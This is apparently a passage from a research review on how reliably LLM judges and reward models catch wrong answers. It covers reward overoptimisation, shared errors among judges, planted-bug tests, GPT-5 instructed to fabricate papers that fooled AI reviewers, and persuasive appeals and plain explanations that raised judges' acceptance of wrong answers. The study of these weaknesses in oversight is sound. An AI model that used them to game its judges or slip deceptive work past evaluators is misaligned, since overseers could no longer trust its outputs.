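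Later work mostly supports the shape of the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score, so its measure of true quality was itself an LLM judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation but helps less with each round. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model lost 43 points of accuracy as its proxy reward rose and its answers filled with citations and legalese.

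Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the picture. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain $\Delta$ in gold reward satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards, $K$ the permitted drift (the square of $d$), $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For small $K$ this gives a square-root rise, as Gao and colleagues had found. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. Data raises it slowly: with $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 lifts the limit by about 37%.

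Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The predicted dependence on data fitted the results well, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. They tested best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, and left human preferences and policy training to future work.

### What a good benchmark score predicts

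More accurate reward models should produce better policies if their test accuracy survives optimisation, but they do not do so reliably. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy quality, and reward models of similar accuracy led to policies of different quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several earlier experiments in which the more accurate reward model did not yield the stronger policy. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight strong reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the lowest-scoring reward model produced the best policy.

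Some accuracy tests predict the results of training with a judge much better than others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on one benchmark explained over 60% of the variation in the policies' results, while their accuracy on another explained less than 10%.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) provides the main evidence against this concern. It found that a reward model's accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of how well people liked the resulting policy. But both measures depend on human approval, so a reward model that favours persuasive errors, as people tend to, could do well on both. The result is therefore compatible with a rising share of convincing wrong answers.

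### Whose errors does training select for?

A developer can use a judge to check a policy trained on human approval, or use the judge's verdicts as the training reward. The same test accuracy means different things in these two cases.

When the reward is human approval, training favours wrong answers that people accept. A separate judge helps to the extent that its errors differ from people's. Suppose people accept 50% of wrong answers and the judge accepts 20%. If their errors are independent, the judge also accepts 20% of the wrong answers that fool people. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, it accepts 28% of them. If every wrong answer that fools the judge also fools people, it accepts 40%. Training can also produce answers unlike any in the test set, in which case these figures may not hold.

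When the judge supplies the reward, training favours the judge's own errors, whether or not people share them. If the earlier judge, with its 12.5% false positive rate, chooses among 32 wrong answers to the same question and its verdicts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is $1 - 0.875^{32}$, or about 99%. Selecting among 32 wrong answers by persuasiveness, as in the earlier example, would raise its false positive rate only to about 50%. Real verdicts on similar answers tend to agree, so the real chance is lower than 99%, and when some of the 32 answers are right, the judge may pick one of those. A later section covers experiments that show what happens when policies are trained against judges.

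### Do judges and people make the same mistakes?

Reward models can inherit weaknesses in human judgement from the preferences in their training data. An LLM judge can inherit them less directly, because it learned from text that people wrote and developers have usually tuned it on human preferences too. It may therefore associate confidence and detail with quality, as people do.

No published work appears to report how often LLM judges and hurried people accept the same wrong answers after RLHF. Researchers have instead measured the overlap between models.

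Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply by being right:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the observed probability that two models choose the same option, and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the probability expected from independent models of the same accuracy. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree.

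One study had nine LLM judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were also more similar to one another. The study is correlational and measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, but it suggests that judges are worst at catching the errors they would make themselves.

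*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) cites a study of over 350 models in which, on some benchmarks, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three equally tempting wrong options, they would match 33% of the time by chance.

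These overlaps reduce the value of a second opinion. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges and concluded that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for $n$ judges with average correlation $\rho$ gives the same figure:

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

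By this formula, no number of similar judges would be worth more than 4.8 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge outperformed the panel because weaker judges that made the same errors as each other could outvote it.

Errors shared between models are little evidence of errors shared with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges and a cheaper, faster kind of judge agreed with each other more than with the raters' labels. This could mean that models share errors that careful raters avoid, though the paper notes that unstated marking conventions and disagreement between raters may also contribute. If models do share distinctive errors, a model judge would be more useful for checking a policy trained on human approval than one trained against another model.

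### When checking is easier than producing

A judge doesn't have to be as good at a task as the policy, which is a reason for optimism. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Goel and colleagues note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks where checking is easier than solving, although a judge's bias towards certain styles may still affect its scores.

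The advantage depends on the answer containing something to check. If the answer is only that 8,051 is prime, the judge has to look for factors itself, which is the original task. Many questions about a long passage are similar, because a judge usually has to read the passage and form its own interpretation to decide whether another is right.

A judge can still do better than people on such questions if it has the source text and enough time to work out its own answer. In the human study, readers had too little time to do this, and the reward models were not given the source story.

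Checks that ignore presentation, such as running a program or searching for a quotation, are the most promising. If a check accepts 10% of plain wrong answers and 10% of persuasive ones, its false positive rate stays at 10% whatever the mix of the two, so the shift from 12.5% to 50% doesn't occur.

But that protection covers only persuasiveness. A policy rewarded for passing a judge's tests can learn to write programs that fail on other inputs, as the programming policy in the human study did. An executable check is safest when it covers most of the ways an answer can be wrong, or when developers keep it out of the training reward.

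## Tests with errors planted in code, reasoning and evidence

In a planted-error test, researchers insert a known flaw into a good output and give the altered output to a judge or critic. Suppose they change one `<` to `<=` in a working program. A critic that points to the changed comparison has found the flaw. If it instead rejects the program for mishandling empty input, which the program actually handles well, it has reached the right verdict but missed the flaw, and it might well have rejected the original program too.

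A critic that objects to everything would reject every altered program, so a test also needs unaltered programs to check whether the critic can tell the two apart. The false alarm rate is how often it rejects the unaltered ones. A full report gives the false positive rate, the false alarm rate and how often the judge identified the actual flaw. For critics that write long reviews, it helps to count invented flaws as well, since a review can contain both the real flaw and several false ones.

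Most tests in this section meet only the third of the four conditions for a direct test. The researchers know which outputs are wrong, but RLHF didn't produce the errors, and the tests don't compare outputs from before and after training.

### Bugs in code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model to find mistakes in code. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

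A critic rewarded for approval could learn to invent convincing bugs. Planting the bugs reduces this risk, because a rater who knows where the bug is can easily tell whether a critique found it. Raters also agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug. But a critic can still add false claims alongside the true one.

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on bugs that ChatGPT had produced on its own and a human rater had caught. For comparison, programmers from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT reviewed the same code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per answer. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the programmers did. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the programmers' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their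 knowledge of particular libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors. Selection explains part of the gap, since a person had already caught every bug in the natural set. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on inserted bugs, which may also have contributed.

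Neither set contains natural errors that people missed, which are the ones that matter most here. Separately, CriticGPT found hundreds of such errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as "flawless", and most of the tasks did not involve code. An automated critic can evidently catch some errors that people have approved. But we don't know how many errors the "flawless" data contained, so we can't tell what fraction CriticGPT found.

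Invented bugs were a persistent problem. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones and more trivial complaints. To control the trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques per answer and picked the one with the highest value of

$$r(\text{critique}) + \lambda \times (\text{number of highlighted passages})$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and a larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques. People also helped. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique, and could delete or edit its comments, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. Both main test sets consisted of code with known bugs, so these comparisons measure false claims about faulty programs and not how often CriticGPT would condemn a correct one.

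### Proving that a program is wrong

A critic can describe a bug so vaguely that it is right by luck. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *Can Language Models Falsify?* with REFUTE, a benchmark in which the model gets a programming problem and a wrong solution and must produce an input on which the solution fails. A computer runs the wrong program and a correct one on that input and compares the results, so the model gets no credit for inventing a bug.

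Contestants on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, wrote the 324 wrong programs, so nobody planted the errors in the usual sense. But the researchers chose programs with subtle errors, giving priority to those that had passed every official test before a rival contestant found a counterexample. They also removed 58 programs that failed on randomly generated inputs and 21 in which the contestant had deliberately hidden a trap. The median program passed 17 tests before failing.

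| Model | Estimated share of problems it can solve | Counterexamples from a plain prompt | With worked examples | With a correct solution supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 2.2% |

Letting models run code raised DeepSeek-R1 to 8.6% but didn't help o3-mini. Sinha and colleagues conclude that checking can be harder than solving, the opposite of the pattern with factorisation in the previous section. The shares in the second column are estimated from the models' contest ratings, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the last column doesn't depend on those estimates, and it shows that even a correct solution did little to help models find where the wrong one failed.

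The researchers also tried comparing each program with a slow, simple solution on many inputs, the method suggested earlier for the programming policy's outputs. o3-mini scored 8.3% with this method. The main obstacle was errors in the simple solution, which led to false counterexamples for about 30% of the programs. When the researchers supplied a correct solution, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 4.0% to 15.1%. The method still refuted some programs that o3-mini had failed to refute in other ways, so it would be useful as one check among several.

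These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are much better programmers, so 9% is not a good estimate of what a judge could do today. The finding more likely to still hold is that models that were good at solving problems were not equally good at refuting wrong solutions. The difficulty of the problem, the number of tests passed and the author's rating all failed to predict which programs the two best models could refute.

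### Flawed reasoning

Work on critics for prose goes back at least to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* by Saunders and colleagues (2022), who used summaries, including some that people had written to be misleading. Evaluators who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided, according to *FindTheFlaws* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025). Because summaries are fairly easy to check against their source, Recchia and colleagues assembled harder material and had experts mark its errors.

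| Dataset | Material | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Worked solutions to 95 problems, mostly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 inserted them and the researchers corrected its work |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Worked solutions to 191 graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions and experts made many of them subtler |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 inserted bugs, and the researchers kept those that GPT-4 then failed to notice |
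| Adversarial MedQA | Answers to 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4 made them while trying to answer |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both of two opposite answers |

Models had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, explain the error. Another model then compared the explanation with the expert's. The table below gives results for the planted errors in GPQA Diamond Plus and for GPT-4's own errors in the medical set. "Flaw found" is the share of all flawed solutions for which the model's explanation matched the expert's.

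| Judge | Planted: false positive rate | Planted: false alarm rate | Planted: flaw found | Natural: false positive rate | Natural: false alarm rate | Natural: flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 62% | 53% | 44% | 6% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8% | 42% | 65% | 21% | 5% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 34% | 41% | 52% | 2% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 46% | 31% | 76% | 0% | 5% |
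| o3-mini | 4% | 45% | 62% | 22% | 0% | 66% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only 4% of the solutions with planted errors, but it also rejected 62% of the correct ones. It identified the right error in 53% of the flawed solutions, so it rejected about two in five of them for what the grader considered the wrong reason. Some of those explanations may deserve more credit. When o3-mini was given the correct and flawed solutions side by side, with labels, it still agreed with the experts about the first error only 74% of the time, which suggests that the location of an error is often debatable.

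The pattern reverses on the medical questions, where every judge accepted more of the wrong answers and rejected far fewer of the right ones. A false positive rate measured on one kind of error can be a poor predictor of the rate on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 4% on the other dataset and 44% on the medical questions. The two datasets differ in subject and format as well as in the origin of their errors, so this isn't clean evidence that natural errors are more convincing.

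The medical set is also closer than the others to a direct test. GPT-4 made the mistakes without being told to mislead, and OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, although that training may not have caused these errors. The gold labels came from an exam's answer key, and the researchers excluded questions on which neither of two clinicians agreed with the key. A single clinician judging the same material accepted 56% of the wrong answers, while o3-mini accepted 22%. So o3-mini caught many wrong answers that the clinician accepted, even though clinicians working on the dataset could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question.

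Newer judges did better still in a later version of the study, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), which added Claude Opus 4 and o3, both from spring 2025. It summarises verdicts with the F1 score, which combines the share of right answers that a judge accepts with the share of its accepted answers that are right. The best score on the medical set, which has 62 right answers and 160 wrong ones, was 0.937. A judge can reach that score only by accepting at most about 8 of the wrong answers, or 5%. The best model also explained 80% of the medical errors correctly, compared with 34% for the clinician. Planted errors in the science questions remained harder to detect, with a best F1 of 0.80 and 69% of flaws found.

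A judge that already knows the answer to an exam question can check the final choice and ignore the argument. This does not work when the conclusion is right but the reasoning is wrong. Recchia and colleagues tested this with arguments that correctly classified a program as working or broken but gave faulty reasons. The best model explained the flaw in only 40% of these arguments, compared with a human baseline of 26%. Experts often disagreed about these cases, so the low figures partly reflect ambiguity. They are still a concern for anyone who relies on a critic, because a critique can also reach the right verdict with an invented explanation.

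### Requiring a checkable witness

One response to invented flaws is to ignore any criticism that comes without proof. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, built a protocol around this idea for mathematics questions that may be too hard for people to grade. A critic must attach a witness to each claimed error, meaning something that a verifier can check by looking at a small part of the answer, such as a counterexample to a lemma or a faulty line of algebra. For a witness $w$ against an answer $a$ to question $q$, the verifier has a limited budget $B$ and returns one of three results:

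$$\mathrm{Check}(w; q, a, B) \in \{\text{upheld},\ \text{rejected},\ \text{unresolved}\}$$

Critics can claim that the answer contains an error, that the question is defective, or that the answer is too obscure for anyone to verify within the budget. The answer fails if a claim of error or obscurity is upheld, and a question found defective is removed from the test.

In this protocol, models both write and answer the questions. A model must answer its own question, and the question counts only if that answer survives criticism from every other model. Another model then tries the question, and the model that wrote it either accepts the answer or challenges it with a witness. The two may debate the claim before a panel of models votes on it. A unanimous vote stands. Otherwise, the claim goes to human adjudicators, who have to assess only that narrow claim rather than a whole proof.

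If the verifier never upholds a false witness, an upheld claim of error proves that the answer is wrong. Marro and colleagues are explicit that an answer without an upheld criticism has only survived scrutiny, so it may still be wrong. In REFUTE, o3-mini with worked examples would have accepted about 91% of the wrong programs if it had accepted every program it couldn't refute. Requiring witnesses therefore reduces false alarms but may greatly raise the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted), depending on how good the critics are at finding proof.

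The obscurity claim could recover some of that loss. A critic could defeat a tangled program like those in the human study without finding the bug, by identifying the parts that nobody could follow in the time available. Training a policy under the same rule would give it some incentive to write readable code.

The unanimous vote is a weak point in the protocol. Models tend to share errors, as the previous section described, so a panel could unanimously uphold a false witness or reject a true one, and no person would see the case. Marro and colleagues tried the protocol on eight models, and the resulting rankings were stable and correlated with other measures of ability. These results support using the protocol to rank models, but they don't establish how many wrong answers go undetected.

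### Papers with invented results

A fabricated result may leave no error in the text, because the numbers can be consistent and the argument valid even if nobody ran the experiment. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) told GPT-5 to write convincing AI research papers with invented data. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers, and the researchers averaged the models' scores.

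The researchers set two acceptance thresholds by first running the same AI reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. One threshold made the AI reviewers' acceptance rate match the conference's. The other was the score above which a paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers. The fabricated papers had acceptance rates of up to 82.0%, depending on how GPT-5 had presented the results.

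The reviewers frequently raised concerns about a paper's integrity and then gave it a score high enough for acceptance, which Jiang and colleagues call a concern-acceptance conflict. Telling them to look for fabrication during the review made only a marginal difference, as did a separate check for fabrication alone. Detection accuracy barely exceeded chance. If the models could hardly tell real papers from fabricated ones, giving their concerns more weight in the final score would not have helped much, because many genuine papers would have lost marks too.

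Adding reviewers would not help either, although the study's own mathematics might seem to suggest it. For $M$ independent reviewers with equal weight, the probability of a wrong decision satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{wrong decision}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{M\gamma^2}{2\sigma^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}(b-a)\gamma}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single review, scores run from $a$ to $b$, and $\gamma$ is the distance between the panel's expected score and the threshold. On a scale from 1 to 10 with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the limit falls from 69% with three reviewers to 2% with thirty. But a "wrong" decision here is one that differs from the decision the panel's expected score would give. If the reviewers tend to score a fabricated paper above the threshold, a larger panel accepts it more reliably.

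This is intended sophistry, since GPT-5 had instructions to deceive. GPT-5 also had no feedback from the reviewers, so the papers were not optimised against them. Training on the reviewers' scores could produce papers that fool them even more often. But the reviewers had only the text of each paper and could not rerun anything. Like the reward models that scored quotations without the story, they lacked the material needed to expose the fabrication, so a low detection rate is weak evidence about judges that have access to the data and code.

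### AI reviews of real papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers much more to work with. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the original manuscripts of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The models could open the supplementary files and any submitted code, run commands and search the web, except for the publisher's pages. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms from the AI reviews and the journals' human reviews.

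| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

Between 14% and 18% of the AI criticisms were wrong or unclear, about twice the rate for the best human reviewer. Most of the wrong ones arose because the models lacked knowledge of a subfield's usual methods, lost track of material across long papers and supplements, or exaggerated minor issues. But the correct ones more often raised something important. GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human on the combined measure, and the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer.

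Two features of the study make the comparison less certain. AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, whereas human reviewers averaged almost nine. Kim and colleagues regard the cap as a stricter standard for the AI reviewers, but it could equally have helped them, because they could leave out their weaker criticisms. Also, when two scientists assessed the same criticism, they disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct, so many of the individual judgements are doubtful even if the averages are sound.

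These papers had no planted errors and nobody has a complete list of their flaws, so a true false positive rate cannot be calculated. The human reviews offer a rough substitute. Of the human criticisms that the scientists judged correct, significant and well supported, a single AI reviewer raised 36% and the three together raised 59%. Human reviewers also overlap little with each other. Counting criticisms of any quality, one human reviewer raised about 26% of another's, and one AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's.

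No human reviewer raised about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and 82% of those were correct. AI reviewers can catch things that several experts missed, although these points were less often highly significant. A second AI reviewer adds less than a second human would, because pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers matched 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two humans.

Rejecting every paper about which a reviewer raises a concern would not resolve the concern-acceptance conflict. Every AI review in this study contained at least two criticisms, as the instructions encouraged, so this rule would have rejected all 82 papers, which were later published. A judge that has to accept or reject needs to estimate how serious a concern is. Planted-error tests that score only whether a critic mentions the flaw don't measure this ability.

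### Do planted errors resemble learned ones?

Recchia and colleagues warn that the errors they planted may differ from those of deceptive models. RLHF also tends to remove the errors that checkers look for first, like the one in the cinema clerk program, but errors planted by hand can include these unless the researchers filter them out.

Some researchers filter planted errors for difficulty, but the filter usually relies on a model. McAleese and colleagues asked their programmers to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though they did not strictly enforce this rule. Suppose the critic catches an easy bug 90% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The easy bug passes the filter with probability $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%, and the hard one with probability $1 - 0.5^3$, or 88%. The filter therefore raises the ratio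 of hard bugs to easy ones about threefold.

That filter selects errors that are hard for the critic, while RLHF on human approval selects errors that are hard for people. If critics and people struggle with different errors, a test with filtered bugs could understate how well the critic would do on learned errors. Results on Python650 are weak evidence for this. GPT-4 had missed all of its bugs. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, accepted 42% of the faulty programs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 10%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rejected 40% of the correct programs, compared with 17% for GPT-4o, so part of the difference comes from a greater tendency to reject any program.

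The wrong programs in REFUTE were filtered more like those in the human study. They passed many tests but failed others, as the trained policy's programs did. On Python650, where the bugs were planted, o3-mini accepted only 2% of the faulty programs, but it found counterexamples for fewer than one in ten of the wrong programs in REFUTE. The REFUTE problems are probably harder, and finding a counterexample is harder than giving a verdict, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the filter. It is still a reason to doubt that the false positive rate would stay at 2% on programs that training has selected to pass tests.

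Planted errors also tend to appear in otherwise correct work. If someone corrupts one step of a valid solution, the other steps may contradict it, and a judge can notice the contradiction without understanding the problem. In the human study, by contrast, the reading policy's false steps fitted the rest of its argument. The misleading solutions in GPQA Diamond Plus imitate such errors better, because experts revised many of them to lead plausibly to a wrong answer.

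Researchers could make planted errors more like learned ones by selecting those that people miss. They would plant many candidate flaws, show the outputs to human evaluators with limited time, and then test the judge on the outputs the evaluators approved and on a random sample of the rest. A higher false positive rate on the approved outputs would show that the judge shares some of people's weaknesses. This method would require far fewer resources than training a policy on human approval, but it selects only once, from errors that someone thought to plant, whereas training can keep adjusting a policy's errors toward whatever earns approval.

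## Wrong answers made persuasive on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of persuasion by keeping a wrong answer fixed and changing only the text that accompanies it. If a judge then accepts the answer more often, the text must be responsible. Researchers can also prompt or fine-tune a model to deceive, and let it choose both the wrong answer and the argument. This is closer to how a trained policy behaves, but it makes a judge's mistakes harder to explain, since some of the wrong answers may just be hard to check.

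Most of the experiments in this section, like the tests with planted errors, meet only the third condition for a direct test, which is that the correct answers are known from an independent source.

### Appeals added to wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to questions from six mathematics benchmarks. They then added seven types of short appeal, such as compliments to the judge, which a fair judge should ignore because they don't make a solution more correct. Fourteen LLM judges scored the solutions for correctness from 0 to 5, with and without the appeals.

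The table gives results for four of the judges (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen2.5). Counting each judge on each benchmark as one case gives 24 cases per type of appeal.

| Type | Content of the appeal | Cases where marks rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change over all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved similar work before | 22 | 3.6% | +3.2% |
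| Reciprocity | Effort deserves a fair return | 23 | 2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | The solution fits the judge's role or values | 20 | 2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert has endorsed the solution | 18 | 2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge is perceptive | 16 | 1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The writer worked under hardship | 7 | 0.9% | −1.0% |

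Hwang and colleagues report averages that leave out every case in which the mark stayed the same or fell. The last column includes those cases, and there appeals to majority opinion and pity lowered marks slightly on average. When a solution claimed majority support, GPT-4o lowered its marks on all six benchmarks, by between 2.6% and 6.5%. Across all seven appeals, GPT-4o's marks fell by an average of 0.7%, while GPT-3.5's rose by 2.4%.

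The effects are also small in absolute terms. The largest rise from any appeal in the 24 cases was 8%, which took GPT-3.5's average mark on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. Even without an appeal, the four judges gave the wrong solutions average marks between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5. Some of this may be fair credit for sound steps, but the marks suggest that the judges' leniency towards wrong solutions was a bigger problem than their response to the appeals. The study reports marks, not verdicts, so it doesn't give a false positive rate. A rise of 0.3 would change a verdict only for a solution just below the pass mark.

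Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not much more resistant to appeals. Appeals raised marks in more cases for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than for the 8-billion-parameter version, and in more cases for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o mini. With Qwen2.5, marks rose in fewer cases for the larger model, 30 of 42 for the 72-billion-parameter version compared with 40 of 42 for the 14-billion one. This measure counts any rise, however small, so if appeals only moved a judge's marks up or down at random, about half the cases would still show a rise. The evidence is too mixed to support a firm conclusion about size.

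Combining appeals had a much larger effect than using one alone. With Qwen2.5 14B as the judge, an appeal to consistency alone raised marks by 1.6% to 3.4%, depending on the benchmark. Adding an appeal to identity brought the rise to between 5.8% and 10.6%. When the same judge compared pairs of solutions to 100 questions, an appeal to consistency in one solution raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%, mostly by turning ties into wins.

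Telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity but did little against appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking it to reason step by step before marking tended to increase the appeals' effect, because the judge often repeated the appeal in its justification. Hwang and colleagues tested both prompts with one judge on one benchmark.

Because all of these solutions were wrong, the results don't show whether a judge that gave them higher marks had become more lenient overall or had lost some of its ability to tell wrong solutions from correct ones. If it would also raise its marks for correct solutions, it might be more lenient but still able to tell the two apart.

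### An ordinary explanation is enough

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges that accept images as well as text. The judges saw both right and wrong answers to questions about images and had to decide whether each answer was correct. The images included medical scans, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there.

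The researchers collected answers from GPT-5.4 mini to 180 questions, of which it got 96 wrong and 84 right. Nobody told it to make mistakes. Each answer then appeared without an explanation or with one of three kinds:

- a plain justification, which GPT-5.4 mini wrote after receiving the answer;
- the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with the answer;
- a persuasive rewrite of that reasoning. Cai and colleagues used 41 techniques and wrote each version once with access to the image and once without, giving 82 persuasive explanations per question.

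Fourteen judges saw the image, the question, the answer and any explanation, but no reference answer. These are the averages over all 14:

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted (false positive rate) | Right answers rejected (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 70.3% | 12.6% |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 71.4% | 11.7% |
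| Persuasive | 29.9% | 70.1% | 12.6% |

The plain justification was as effective as the persuasive rewrites. Three language models also rated how much rhetoric each technique added, and across the 41 techniques these ratings did not correlate with the rise in the false positive rate. The rewrites kept the evidence of the original reasoning, so the comparison shows that rhetoric added little to an explanation that already sounded plausible. It doesn't measure the effect of adding new evidence, such as invented statistics.

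Judges became more willing to accept right answers as well as wrong ones. To separate leniency from a loss of ability, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\mathrm{CRR}) - z(\mathrm{IRR}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\mathrm{CRR}) + z(\mathrm{IRR})\big]$$

CRR is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, IRR is the share of right answers that it rejects, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the judge separates right from wrong answers better. A lower $c$ means it is more likely to accept an answer, whether right or wrong.

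When these formulas are applied to the average rates in the table, a plain explanation lowers $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84 and raises $d'$ only from 0.54 to 0.61. When Cai and colleagues calculated the measures for each judge and then averaged them, $c$ fell by 0.39 and the change in $d'$ was too small to distinguish from zero. So on average the judges accepted answers more readily but kept their limited ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

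This change barely shows in the judges' overall accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points because the extra right answers they accepted offset most of the extra wrong ones. The effect on a measured pass rate is much larger. Suppose half of a policy's answers are wrong, and developers train it to add plain explanations without changing any answer. At the average rates in the table, the judges' acceptance rate would rise from 67% to 79%, and the policy would appear to have improved by 12 points.

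If explanations only lower the judges' standard for accepting an answer, a stricter cut-off could reverse the effect, though the false alarm rate would return to its old level. But the shift varied a great deal between judges, so no single correction would work for all of them.

| Judge | False positive rate, no explanation → plain | False alarm rate, no explanation → plain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5% → 32.3% | 9.5% → 10.7% |
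| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 61.5% | 22.6% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% → 72.9% | 9.5% → 8.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.2% → 74.0% | 27.4% → 9.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.3% → 89.6% | 19.0% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 33.3% → 72.9% | 60.7% → 23.8% |

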